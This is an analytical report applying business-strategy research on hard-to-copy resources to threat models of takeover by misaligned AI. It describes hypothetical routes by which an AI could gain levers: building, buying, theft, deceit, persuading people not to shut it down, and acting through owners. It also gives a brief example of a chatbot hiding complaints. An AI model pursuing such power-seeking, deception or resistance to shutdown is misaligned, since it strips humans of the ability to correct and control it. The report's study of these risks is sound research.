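# Non-replicable resources as a limit on takeover by misaligned AI

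## Why resources matter to the question of AI takeover

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems gain so much power that humans can no longer correct, constrain or replace them. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised versions of this worry in the early decades of computing. Much of the debate since then has concerned capability, meaning how intelligent AI systems might become, how quickly, and whether anyone could still direct them. But a system could be more intelligent than any living person and still own no factory, hold no office and have no right to sign a lease. To get much done outside a computer, it would need machines, money and people that others currently control.

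People disagree about how much this would hold an AI back. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky compares AIs without bodies to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Karnofsky would worry about those humans, and worries about the AIs for the same reason. *Precedents for the unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies, compares a superintelligence to the Normans, who turned a small stock of resources into lasting control over larger and older societies.

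Research on business strategy gives some reason to doubt that this would be easy. Researchers ask why some firms keep an advantage for years even though capable, well-funded rivals want to copy it. Part of the answer is that these firms have non-replicable resources, which a capable rival cannot reproduce in the time available, however much it spends. Applying that answer to AI is an inference, and it may fail in some cases because an AI might steal what a firm would have to build.

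### What the terms mean

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. Suppose a shop sets up a chatbot to reduce complaints, and the chatbot learns to hide the complaints form. This can happen without anyone designing the chatbot to be malicious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

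An AI takeover resembles a hired manager changing the locks, the bank signatories and the company's rules until the owners can no longer dismiss the manager.

Loss of control is a wider category than takeover. It covers every outcome in which AI runs outside anyone's control with no clear way back, whether the AI seized power or people drifted into dependence on it. For example, if software handles an office's whole payroll and the last clerk who understood the payroll retired years ago, the office has lost a little control even though nobody took it.

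Definitions of loss of control vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concentrates on "active" cases, in which AI systems undermine human control, and largely sets aside "passive" ones, in which people come to rely on AI too heavily. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". California's Senate Bill 53 also covers loss of control, yet *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found little basis for a common definition that people could act on. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. On their account, enough disruption would cause humans to lose control even if no AI gained it. The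 choice of definition matters to any argument from resources, because a shortage of resources might stop an AI from seizing power without preventing drift, in which humans hand over the resources themselves.

A lever is a resource or position that lets its holder change what happens, such as computing power, money, legal title, an office or armed force. If a company's bank account requires two signatures for payments, the authority to give the second is a small lever. A clerk who holds it can stop a payment that a much cleverer colleague has spent weeks arranging.

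*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists similar resources and adds a caution: their value depends on the alternatives, and on the cost of getting and using them. A short piece of mathematics makes the point. Let Π₁ be the set of plans open to a system before it gains a resource, and Π₂ the set afterwards. Assume that every old plan remains available, at no extra cost and with its old value V. Then the best attainable expected value (the supremum, or "sup") cannot fall:

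sup V over Π₂ ≥ sup V over Π₁

But it doesn't necessarily rise. An extra lever doesn't help an AI that has an equally good plan without it, so denying the AI that lever doesn't hinder it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. In *Superintelligence 7*, the notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) points out that extreme capability does not automatically bring this advantage. All the copies of one AI might together outperform humanity but still work for many different owners, with no common strategy.

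Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed to the same notes, roughly estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. A commenter objected that this set the bar too high, since a project could steal wealth instead of earning it, or aim at a small and critical part of the economy such as the armed forces. Christiano replied that theft works only for a project that is better at it than the rest of the world, and that an economically dominant firm would more probably lose its own assets to force than get away with taking everyone else's. Their disagreement concerns resources at least as much as intelligence.

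### Power to act and power over people

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales argues that AI could gain power without humans losing it, because "power" covers two things. Power-to is the capacity to take a broad range of actions, and power-over is the ability to get other people to do what they would not otherwise do.

One party can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer and grows rich from it can do more, and so can the patients it cures. Power-over can also be harmless. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. Bales uses "domination" for illegitimate power-over, which is the only one of these kinds of power that always has a victim.

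The standard argument that AI systems will seek power is that money, computers and energy help with almost any goal. This is a claim about power-to, the ability to achieve goals, whereas the standard fear is about power-over, or control over others. The first does not imply the second, so an argument from one to the other is invalid without a premise that connects them.

Bales suggests that an AI might seek power over humans as a means, either to use their labour or to stop them from shutting it down or building a competitor. It might also harm humans while gathering power-to, depending on how it does so. Someone who invents a better way of mining can leave everyone with more metal, whereas a thief, or a buyer who takes the last of the easily reached ore, leaves others with less. The extent of the harm also depends on the AI's goals. An AI with a modest task needs modest resources, but one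 with a goal that spans centuries and can never be completed has a reason to take nearly everything.

Bales describes two possible harms besides domination. Incapacitation means people can no longer obtain food and shelter or build decent lives, and disenfranchisement means humanity no longer shapes the direction of civilisation. Humans might be disenfranchised without suffering the other two harms, for example if they lived well on Earth while AI systems ran the rest of the galaxy.

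The route through power-over works only within what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, where the AI is strong enough to overpower humans yet still needs their labour or fears their resistance. Bales does not discuss non-replicable resources, but the argument implies that if humans hold something a powerful AI needs and cannot copy, the AI has a reason both to keep them alive and to control them. It might prefer to trade, since humans would retaliate against force with whatever AI systems they still controlled, but it might not. An AI that needed nothing from humans would have one fewer reason to avoid harming them. Holding a scarce resource therefore gives humans some protection against a takeover but does not guarantee that they would be treated well. Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment rests on strong claims about future AI, and that the arguments for those claims remain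 speculative.

### The argument in four steps

Meanwhile, AI capability is rising fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company's agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) could do well-defined research under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. Performance is uneven, however. Efosa Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

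Suppose that such gaps close. The case for thinking that resources would still hold a misaligned AI back runs as follows.

1. To take over, AI systems need certain levers, among them computing power, physical production, money and legal standing, and human cooperation.
2. Nobody, however capable, can copy some of these levers quickly.
3. Humans hold those levers.
4. So capability alone is not enough for a takeover.

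The steps combine claims from strategy research with claims from research on AI risk, and the combination is an inference of its own.

Step one is strongest for computing power. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, compares compute to food but notes that a person can turn only so much food into thought, while an agent with more compute can run larger swarms, with more reasoning steps and more memory. An agent without compute cannot run at all. The need for the other resources is less obvious, and an AI with capable robots might not need human workers. The relevant evidence is how much hardware a large population of AI agents needs, and what chips, electricity and repairs that hardware requires. Older discussions often skipped these details because, as Joe Carlsmith argues in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, they assumed AIs would be able to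 take over very easily and by many paths.

To judge step two, we need strategy research on failed imitation and evidence of how long people take to build chip plants, power stations, reputations and alliances. What counts as "quickly" also matters, because a resource that takes ten years to copy is a serious obstacle to an AI that expects humans to replace it within two years, but a minor one to an AI that can wait.

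Step three looks secure as a matter of law. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) starts from the fact that humans hold property rights. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AI legal ownership of its compute and its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which would be pointless if AI already owned them. But owning a resource doesn't by itself keep others from using it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes an AI system's access (the resources and channels through which it can affect the world) from its permissions (what it has authority to do). A thief with a stolen password has access without permission and can still do a lot of damage. So the law of ownership settles only part of step three, and the rest depends on how well AI systems can break into computers, open accounts, move money and win people over.

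Step four does not follow from the other steps alone. An AI that cannot copy a resource might buy it, borrow it, steal it, persuade its holder, or reach the same end some other way. The argument therefore also needs the premises that humans would keep control of these resources and that no substitute would work. The most direct test of these premises is past cases in which a small, clever or well-organised group beat a richer one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lends the conclusion some support, since it treats capability as one of three conditions for loss of control, alongside a propensity to use the capability harmfully and a deployment environment that gives the opportunity. But AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes the standard worry that superhuman AI would gradually come to control the future by accruing power and resources that were more available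 to it than to humans. If that is right, an AI would use its capability to acquire the resources, so its lack of them at the start is only weak evidence against a takeover.

### Preventing, delaying or redirecting a takeover

A barrier is anything, such as time, scale, law or secrecy, that stops a rival from copying a resource. People who argue that barriers matter may mean that barriers prevent takeover, delay it, or change its form. These claims need different evidence, and it is easy to mistake proof of one for proof of another.

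The claim that non-replicable resources would prevent takeover is by far the hardest to establish. It requires every workable path to takeover to depend on some resource the AI could never obtain, so a single good substitute would refute it.

A resource limit can delay a takeover without being strict enough to prevent one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this delay by comparing the computing capacity that existing infrastructure can support with the capacity that a given capability requires. When software improves faster than people can build infrastructure, a capability may be possible in principle but delayed until there is enough hardware to run it. Better algorithms can shorten the delay without any new construction, because they reduce the computing capacity required.

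Estimates of such delays differ enormously. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss self-sufficient AI, Cotra's term for AI systems that, together with their machines, could keep running and multiplying if every human died. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never happen. A permanent delay would prevent takeovers, but only those in which the AI does without humans. The value of a shorter delay depends on how people use the time, and the AI can use it too.

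Barriers may also change how an AI takes over without changing whether or when it does. An AI that cannot build its own factories or raise its own army has a reason to work through people who already have them. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Grace's notes, suggested that a takeover might look like a world war between human factions rather than a war between robots and humans. An AI might manipulate events or advise one side, and somehow be in charge once the fighting stopped. In that case, the difficulty of building a robot army would not have affected the outcome. Similarly, a ten-year wait for new chip plants would slow an AI that had to make its own chips, but not one that persuaded the owner of an existing data centre to help.

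## What makes a resource hard to copy

How long a rival must wait for a resource depends largely on how people acquire it. Business researchers have studied this since the 1980s under the name "resource-based view", which explains a firm's lasting success by its resources rather than its industry. Barney, Ketchen and Wright (2011), in *The Future of Resource-Based Theory*, count Edith Penrose's 1959 work on how resources drive and limit a firm's growth as a forerunner, though most strategists in the 1980s still focused on markets and competitors. All of this research concerns firms competing for profit.

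### What money can buy

A strategy's profit depends on what it costs to carry out as well as on what it brings in. *Strategic Factor Markets* (Barney, 1986) is about the markets where firms buy much of what a strategy needs. Barney argues that a buyer in these markets comes out ahead only by knowing something the other bidders don't, or by being lucky. Suppose five hotel chains all know that a certain beachfront site would add $10 million to the profits of whichever chain owned it. They will bid against one another until the price is close to $10 million, leaving the winner with almost no gain.

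Bargains do exist. According to *The Economics of Strategic Opportunity*, they appear whenever prices fail to reflect the value of a resource in its best use. Lockett, Thompson and Morgenstern (2009), in *The development of the resource-based view of the firm*, describe two ways for a buyer to profit: the seller may not know what the resource is worth, or the buyer may already own something unusual that makes it worth more. They also write the general point as an equation for the profit Π on a product:

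Π = PQ − Σ pᵢrᵢ

Here P is the product's price, Q is the quantity sold, and rᵢ is the amount of input i that the firm uses at price pᵢ. If rivals sell the same product and Π stays above zero for years, the firm must be getting at least one input on better terms than its rivals, and something must be stopping them from matching those terms.

Unlike these firms, a power-seeking AI doesn't need to make a profit. If it pays full price for a data centre, it gains nothing in Barney's sense but still gets the data centre. Competition between buyers therefore gives humans little protection. Something does not count as a non-replicable resource if it is for sale, the AI can afford it, and the seller can deliver it in time.

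### Benefits and barriers

In *Firm resources and sustained competitive advantage* (1991), Barney proposed four tests for whether a resource might give a firm a lasting advantage. The resource must be valuable, helping the firm exploit an opportunity or fend off a threat. It must also be rare among current and likely competitors, hard to imitate, and hard to substitute. A hotel's private beach is valuable if guests pay more for it, rare if no other hotel nearby has one, and hard to imitate because rivals can't easily create a coastline. But if a rival can attract the same guests with a good swimming pool, the beach is not hard to substitute. Barney later added that the firm must also be organised to use its resources.

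Peteraf (1993), in *The Cornerstones of Competitive Advantage*, explains what keeps competition from eroding an advantage. For example, a few firms might be able to make a product for $6 while everyone else needs $10. If the efficient firms cannot expand fast enough to supply every buyer, some buyers need the higher-cost firms' output, so the price settles at $10 and the efficient firms keep $4 on each unit. If the other firms learn to produce for $6, competition pushes the price down to $6 and the $4 disappears. So the advantage lasts only if firms differ to begin with and something preserves the difference. Peteraf adds Barney's condition that the efficient firms must not have paid so much for their resources that it cancelled the whole gain.

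The resource must also stay with the firm that has it. Peteraf writes that a scientist with a Nobel Prize is a poor basis for a lasting advantage if the scientist could be just as productive at another employer. The firm is in a better position if the scientist's work depends on a particular team or on managers who are unusually good with creative people.

In Peteraf's account, the superior resource only has to be limited in supply, so several firms can hold it and all of them can profit. Similarly, a resource could hold back an AI even if thousands of people and companies had it, as long as the AI couldn't get it from any of them or make more of it. A widely held resource is harder to monopolise but gives the AI more owners to approach.

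Peteraf lists several "isolating mechanisms", the strategy scholar Richard Rumelt's term for things that protect a firm from imitation. They include property rights, time lags, gaps in rivals' information, reputation, buyers' costs of switching supplier, and economies of scale where production needs specialised equipment. Property rights restrain only a rival that obeys the law or fears the courts.

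In the book *7 Powers* (2016), the investor and strategy adviser Hamilton Helmer turned much of this into a rule that lasting power needs both a benefit and a barrier. The benefit lets the firm charge more or spend less, and the barrier keeps rivals from matching it. A café that opens earlier may gain customers, but it has no barrier, because the café across the road can do the same next week. A secret recipe is hard to copy, but it gives the firm no benefit if nobody likes it.

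Scale economies are one of Helmer's cases. If a television series costs $60 million to make, a streaming service with 20 million subscribers spends $3 per subscriber on it, while a service with one million spends $60. The small service could try to grow by cutting its prices, but it would lose money for years and the large one could cut prices too. A network effect is hard to copy because users are reluctant to join a messaging service that their friends don't use, however good the software. Helmer also describes "cornered resources", which are exclusive assets such as a patent or a group of people who will work only with each other.

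Some of these barriers would work better than others against an AI. Scale protects the large streaming service partly because a newcomer's investors won't accept heavy losses forever. An AI that wanted users or factories for reasons other than profit might accept those losses until its money ran out. A network effect depends less on the newcomer's finances, because people must still decide to switch.

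### Stocks, flows and the bathtub

Barney (1986) assumed that firms can buy what they need. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, doubted this and pointed to one of Barney's own examples, corporate reputation. A business school known for its teaching cannot buy a reputation for excellent research. A company cannot buy its customers' trust either. Dierickx and Cool quote the economist Kenneth Arrow, who observed that if you have to buy trust, "you already have some doubts about what you've bought". A company has to earn trust through a history of honest dealing.

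Skills can be equally hard to buy ready-made. A firm can hire workers, but it must train them to use its own methods and equipment. Jacobides, Winter and Kassberger (2010), in *The Dynamics of Wealth, Profit and Sustainable Advantage*, show how firms can invest in customising ordinary purchased inputs, turning them into distinctive resources that competitors may not be able to buy.

Dierickx and Cool compare building such resources to filling a bathtub. The water in the tub is the stock, for example everything a firm's engineers know. The water coming through the tap is the flow, such as this year's research spending, and the water leaking out is knowledge going out of date. A firm that lacks the knowledge can raise its research spending immediately, but the knowledge will still take time to build up.

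Barney replied in the same issue of the journal that these stocks extend the earlier model rather than limit it, because building a stock also has a cost, which can be compared with the stock's value. Dierickx and Cool had already accepted that firms can compete away the gains from building resources just as they compete away the gains from buying them. This point is important for profits, but the time needed to build a stock matters more for takeover, and Dierickx and Cool say much more about that. They identify five properties that can make a stock hard to imitate, and note that many stocks have none of them.

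#### Time compression diseconomies

An American visitor asks a British lord how he got such a gorgeous lawn. The lord lists good soil, fine seed, fertiliser, daily watering and weekly mowing, which the visitor thinks sounds easy, but the lord adds that the work has to be kept up for five centuries.

Time compression diseconomies are the losses that come from rushing. Dierickx and Cool give the example of a business degree, where students on a one-year course may learn less than students on a two-year course even if the school doubles every input except time. They also cite evidence that crash research programmes usually achieve less than programmes that spend at a lower rate over a proportionally longer period.

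#### Asset mass efficiencies

Sometimes having a lot of a resource makes it easier to get more. A laboratory that knows a great deal is often better placed to make the next discovery, and a product with many users can attract others by word of mouth or because it becomes more useful as people join. A newcomer therefore grows slowly at first, when it most needs to catch up. Catching up is even harder if the resource is useless below a minimum size. A car maker entering a new region, for instance, may find its first few dealers the hardest to sign.

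#### Interconnectedness

A resource may be hard to build up because another is missing. Many product improvements begin with customers' requests and complaints, so a manufacturer without a large service network hears fewer of them and may struggle to develop its technology. More research spending would not fully solve this, because the manufacturer would still lack the service network.

Lists of resources are misleading when one resource depends on another. A rival might be able to copy each item separately but not all of them, because it can't properly start on one until it has another.

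#### Erosion

All stocks decay without upkeep. Machines wear out, know-how becomes obsolete, and brand awareness fades as consumers forget the brand or leave the market and new ones arrive who don't know it. Fast decay weakens the leader's position because the leader has more to lose. But a leader can still stay ahead if its size or other resources make upkeep cheaper for it than for its rivals.

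Dierickx and Cool argue that a firm can use stocks, such as factory capacity or loyal customers, as a credible deterrent to newcomers, but generally not flows, such as its advertising budget, because it could change a flow as soon as a newcomer arrived. A stock is a more credible deterrent if it decays slowly.

#### Causal ambiguity

Sometimes people don't know what produced a stock, so a rival can't tell what to copy. Dierickx and Cool compare drug research to playing slot machines, where few firms hit the jackpot and a firm's existing stocks determine its odds. Even the owner sometimes can't list the causes of its success. Birger Wernerfelt, who coined the term "resource-based view", suggested that a company like Walmart may contain 10,000 little ideas, each worth $100,000 a year or less. Such a company has no single secret that a rival could find and copy.

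Causal ambiguity may be the property that AI weakens most. Much of it exists because people can observe and keep track of only so much, and a system that could read all of a company's records might find patterns that its managers had missed. The system still wouldn't learn tacit knowledge, the know-how people use but have never written down, unless it could also watch them work or question them.

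### A worked example

A simple formula shows how some of these properties interact:

next stock = (1 − decay) × stock + √spending

The square root means quadrupling spending in one period only doubles what it adds to the stock. The formula is an illustration, not an estimate from data.

Suppose the builder starts with no stock and the stock does not decay. Spending 1 unit in each of four periods adds 1 each time, giving a stock of 4. Spending 2 units in each of two periods adds √2, or about 1.41, each time, giving a stock of 2.83. Total spending is 4 units in both cases, but building in half the time produces about 30% less stock.

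Building a stock of 4 over two periods would cost 4 units per period, or 8 in total. Building it in one period would cost 16. In general, building a stock S in equal steps over T periods costs S²/T, so halving the time doubles the cost.

Decay changes the comparison:

| Decay per period | Stock after spending 1 for four periods | Stock after spending 2 for two periods |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 2.83 |
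| 20% | 2.95 | 2.55 |
| 50% | 1.88 | 2.12 |

Each figure is the stock left when spending ends. The slower programme finishes with more only if decay is below about 36% per period. Above that rate the rushed programme finishes with more, because most of the slower programme's early work has decayed by the end.

Decay also shrinks a leader's advantage. If a leader starts with a stock of 5, a rival starts with nothing, and both spend the same amount, the gap between them falls by the rate of decay every period. At 20% decay, the gap shrinks to about 0.5 after ten periods, while with no decay it stays at 5. A centuries-old land title might therefore outlast a two-year-old lead in software, even if the two look like similar advantages today.

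The formula also has a limitation that matters for takeover. A rich enough rival can always spend 16 units and have the stock in one period. Such a resource is expensive to copy quickly, but it isn't strictly non-replicable, which would mean it was out of reach whatever the rival spent. That requires a ceiling on how much spending can add. If nobody can add more than 1 unit per period, everyone needs four periods to build a stock of 4. The lord's lawn has such a ceiling, since grass grows only so fast. A cleverer rival might get more out of each unit of spending and so shorten the wait, but only until it reached a ceiling that cleverness could not raise.

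To show that a resource is non-replicable, one needs evidence that at some point extra money stopped buying extra speed, not just that people who hurried paid more.

### Getting around the resource

Even a resource that nobody can copy may stop protecting its owner. In the 1970s and 1980s, Xerox had a large network of technicians who repaired its photocopiers, and a rival would have needed years to build another. Canon instead used its research skills to design copiers that needed much less servicing. According to Dierickx and Cool, this made Xerox's network partly obsolete in the market for low- and medium-volume machines, because buyers no longer got much value from it.

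The repair network remained as hard to copy as before, but Canon did not need one because it had found a different way to give customers a working copier. AI could likewise find a way to do without a resource it seems to need, and evidence that people build that resource slowly would not rule this out.

Kraaijenbrink, Spender and Groen (2009) point out in *The resource-based view* that most of the theory assumes resources that only one user can have at a time, but several firms can use the same knowledge at once, and using it may even increase it. A rival that obtains a copy of a design has the whole design at once, however many years the original took to develop. Dierickx and Cool's bathtub model of gradual accumulation therefore applies better to research capability than to any specific technology. Someone who copied all of a laboratory's files would have its past results, but might be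 no better at producing new ones.

### How long advantages last

Few firms stay ahead of their competitors for a long time, which suggests that strong barriers to copying are uncommon. In *Sustained competitive advantage*, Wiggins and Ruefli (2002) examined 6,772 firms in 40 industries over 25 years and found that only a very small minority achieved superior economic performance, and that it very rarely lasted long. *Persistent Winning and Losing*, a book excerpt published by InformIT, reports that only about 3% of the 1,000 largest US corporations consistently and significantly outperformed their industry's average from 1992 to 2002.

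*Performance persistence in the presence of higher-order resources*, by the strategy researcher Wibbens, uses a different method and gives a longer estimate, with the average competitive advantage lasting about 18 years. The model includes both operating resources, such as brands, patents and specialised plants, and "higher-order" resources, such as good forecasting and skill in buying other companies. Higher-order resources don't raise profits directly but help a firm keep acquiring better operating resources. Wibbens based the model on data from 4,000 US firms over three decades, according to Workplace Insight (2019).

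The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Wiggins and Ruefli looked for firms whose superior results persisted and found few, while Wibbens used a particular model to estimate how long an advantage lasts on average. The rarity of persistent superior results is closer to a direct observation than the 18-year figure, which depends on Wibbens's model.

Higher-order resources also raise an old problem for the theory. David Collis pointed out in 1994 that a firm with the best products today will eventually lose to a firm that is better at learning to make good products, and the same argument applies at every level above that. Kraaijenbrink and colleagues think this matters little in practice, because the theory has become artificial by the third level and because firms need their ordinary abilities as much as their higher ones. It might matter more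 for AI. If a system could improve its methods of acquiring resources, any estimate based on its present methods would go out of date, though the system would still have to acquire the resources.

It is uncertain whether firms' competitive advantages are becoming shorter-lived. Wiggins and Ruefli found in *Schumpeter's ghost* (2005) that they had become significantly harder to sustain. But in *Are Technology-Intensive Industries More Dynamically Competitive?* (2010), Vaaler and McNamara found only four earlier studies that had tested the idea across many industries and several years, of which two supported it and two found against it.

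These figures should make us doubt any claim that a particular resource can never be copied, because managers have presumably believed that about many resources that were later copied. However, the figures are poor estimates of how long an AI would have to wait. Profits can fall while a resource remains just as hard to copy, as happened with Xerox's repair network. A firm may also face dozens of competitors at once, any of which might find a way around the difficulty, while the number of AI systems attempting a takeover could be much smaller or much larger.

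### How well the theory predicts performance

The duration studies don't measure resources, so they can't show that resources are why some firms stay ahead. Other researchers have looked for a direct link between firms' resources and their performance. In a 2007 review described by Lockett and colleagues, Scott Newbert found 55 relevant studies in the management literature, only 53% of which supported the link. Newbert thought this was about as good as the record of other theories of strategy. He also found that combinations of resources and abilities explained performance better than single resources did. Lockett and colleagues, who work in the field, suspect that the true level of support is lower, because journals tend to reject papers that find no effect.

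A 2008 meta-analysis by Crook and colleagues was more favourable than Newbert's count of supportive studies. Barney and colleagues say it established that strategic resources explain a significant portion of the variation in performance. Counting supportive studies can understate a modest effect when many small studies are each too weak to detect it. Pooling the results avoids this problem but doesn't remove publication bias, since unpublished studies are usually missing from the pool too.

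Hard-to-copy resources are difficult to study, partly because they are difficult to measure. Lockett and colleagues suggest that researchers look at what is easiest to see. Researchers can count patents or years of schooling, but the theory is most interested in resources such as an organisation's ability to learn, which nobody can observe directly. Causal ambiguity adds to the problem, because if competitors in the same industry can't work out why a firm succeeds, a researcher probably can't either. And if drug companies that spend more on research also earn more, the higher earnings may have funded the research rather than resulted from it.

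Studies of a single industry avoid some of these problems. Steven Klepper and Kenneth Simons studied US television makers and found that experience in radio was a major reason why some entrants succeeded from the 1950s to the 1970s. That experience still gave an advantage after 1965, when colour television began to dominate. This is good evidence that experience built up in one period can keep its value through a considerable change in technology, but it doesn't show how long a determined newcomer would have needed to acquire it.

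### The charge of circularity

In 2001 Richard Priem and John Butler made the more basic criticism that the theory is true by definition and therefore explains nothing. Kraaijenbrink and colleagues show this by putting Barney's 1991 definitions side by side. A firm's resources are the things it controls that let it carry out strategies to improve its efficiency and effectiveness, and they are valuable when they let it carry out such strategies. A firm has a competitive advantage when it is carrying out a value-creating strategy that no current or potential competitor is carrying out. Claiming that valuable and rare resources lead to competitive advantage is therefore close to claiming that firms with an advantage have an advantage.

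Barney (2001) answered yes to the title question of *Is the Resource-Based "View" a Useful Perspective for Strategic Management Research?*, arguing that researchers can state the theory in testable form and that the market, which is outside the theory, determines a resource's value. Kraaijenbrink and colleagues accept that an outside measure of value would remove the circularity but say the theory doesn't provide one. They consider treating the theory as a practical guide to what managers should look for, or separating cause from effect by measuring a firm's resources at one date and its advantage at a later one. They conclude that the resource-based view is still more of a guide than a theory.

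It is easy to make the same mistake about AI by calling a resource non-replicable because no AI has copied it, then explaining the absence of a takeover by saying that AI lacks non-replicable resources. That explanation is empty. To avoid this, we have to estimate how long copying would take, using evidence that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as how long it has taken to build power stations when the builders had plenty of money and every reason to hurry. Such an estimate is informative because it could turn out to be wrong.

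This works only if the past is a reasonable guide. Barney has acknowledged that the theory holds as long as the rules of the game in an industry stay relatively fixed, since new technologies and markets can drastically change what a resource is worth. Advanced AI could change the rules in many industries at once. Old records should still be useful for delays caused by grass growing or concrete setting, but they may be much less useful for delays caused by hiring and training enough engineers, because an AI that can do the engineers' work would not have to wait for them.

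## How an AI could obtain or avoid needing a resource it cannot copy

A company that can't copy a rival's resource may still be able to get it. The strategy researchers Laurence Capron and Will Mitchell give such a company three options, which Capron explains in the Thinkers50 interview *Laurence Capron on Build, Borrow or Buy*. It can develop the resource itself, borrow it through a licence or an alliance, or buy the business that has it. They don't include theft, because courts would make a company return what it stole. A misaligned AI might have less to fear from courts, so theft might also be an option for it.

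### Where the business analogy fails

The economist Jack Hirshleifer writes in *The Dark Side of the Force* that you can win a race by running faster or by tripping your opponent. Similarly, you can make a living by producing things or by taking what other people produce. He complains that economists have studied production and trade almost exclusively. The words "crime", "war" and "politics" don't appear in the index of Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics*.

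Foss and Foss (2005), in *Resources and Transaction Costs*, find a similar gap in the resource-based view, which deals mainly with protection against imitation. They use "capture" for any effort to get value from others without compensating them. In their example, an insurance company invents a new kind of accident cover and legally prevents anyone from copying it. But the company can't tell careful customers from accident-prone ones, so the accident-prone ones claim more than they pay for. In the extreme case, this wipes out the company's profit even though no rival has copied the cover.

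An AI seeking control would also have a different aim from a firm. It would need only enough power to stop humans from correcting, constraining or replacing it, and that could require much less than the largest share of any market. But a misaligned AI would probably have to withstand a government determined to shut it down, which a firm that beats its competitors doesn't usually have to do.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* models an AI that wants zinc owned by humans and gives no weight to human welfare. The AI gets S if it steals and goes unpunished, E if it trades, and −P if humans punish it, where S > E > −P. The humans lose H from theft and C from punishing it. They punish theft only if C is less than H, and the AI trades if it expects punishment. For example, if the humans would lose 10 from theft and 4 from punishing it, the AI trades, but if they would lose 15 from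 punishing it, the AI steals.

In this model, the law protects a resource only while humans can enforce the law without unacceptable losses. The model also assumes that humans would notice a theft and know who did it. A capable AI would try to prevent both.

Even an AI too strong to punish might not take everything. Let T be what it gets in each period by taking a moderate share, and s what it gets in each later period if it takes everything at the start and people then produce less. Let δ be its discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for a more patient AI. It takes the moderate share if:

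δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, the AI holds back as long as δ is at least 0.5. An AI that expects to exist for centuries could easily be that patient. But this result requires s to be lower than T, so the AI must lose something when people have no reason to work. If machines could replace the workers, s might be as high as T, and then the AI would not hold back however patient it was.

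### Five routes to a lever

An AI that lacks a resource could build it, buy it, act through its owner, take it, or do without it. This list is this report's own adaptation of Capron and Mitchell's options to a rival that may ignore the law, and isn't taken from the strategy or AI literature. The claims below about which of Dierickx and Cool's five properties matter for each route are also this report's inferences.

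#### Build it

All five properties can hinder an AI that tries to build its own version of a resource. Causal ambiguity would probably weaken first. Time compression diseconomies would remain wherever the AI had to wait for a physical process, and asset mass efficiencies would still favour whoever already had a lot of the resource. The AI would also have to build any other resources that the first one depends on, and maintain them all.

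Capron says companies usually try to build a resource themselves first, even when they are badly suited to it, and look elsewhere only after failing. An AI in a hurry would have good reason to skip the attempt to build.

#### Buy it

A buyer benefits from the years the seller spent building, so time compression diseconomies and asset mass efficiencies mostly stop mattering. Causal ambiguity also matters less, because a buyer can use a working factory without knowing exactly why it works.

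Interconnectedness remains a problem, especially if the resource depends on people. Capron describes a study of 162 telecom firms in which 80% chose acquisitions over alliances to get exclusive access to another firm's capabilities, but only 27% of the acquirers extracted the value of those capabilities. Staff can leave or stop cooperating after an acquisition, and the resource then erodes soon after the buyer has paid for it.

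If Barney (1986) is right, an AI that forecasts better than other bidders could find underpriced resources. Barney thought that a firm could get better expectations by analysing its own skills, but not by analysing its competitive environment, because that wouldn't give any firm an advantage over the others. The claim about the competitive environment may not hold if one bidder is an AI that forecasts much better than the rest. Makadok and Barney (2001) modelled how firms decide what information to gather before they bid.

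Suppose everyone else values a disused factory at $10 million, but an AI correctly predicts that a new railway will make it worth $15 million. The AI can buy it for slightly more than $10 million. If it kept buying things at 80% of their true value and reselling them at full value, its money would grow by 25% each time, and about ninefold after ten rounds. This would require a steady supply of bargains and other buyers who were slow to copy its bids. To resell the factory at a profit, the AI would also have to wait until other buyers agreed with its forecast. It could benefit from using the factory without their agreement, as long as the forecast was correct.

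#### Act through the owner

An owner can let an AI use a resource without giving up ownership. For example, a shipping company might let an AI plan its routes and give orders to its crews. The AI doesn't have to copy the fleet to control it, so none of the five properties prevents this. The company may have a good reason to delegate, such as lower fuel bills.

An AI could also use persuasion or deceit. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that a superintelligence would persuade people to leave it plugged in.

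On this route, the owner's ability to take back control protects the resource. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that delegation alone doesn't permanently disempower people, who may still have the right to decide, other options, and institutions that can change the arrangement. But these protections can weaken. If the shipping company's route planners retire and nobody trains successors, its own planning skill erodes, and the properties that kept rivals from copying that skill, such as time compression diseconomies, also make it slow to rebuild.

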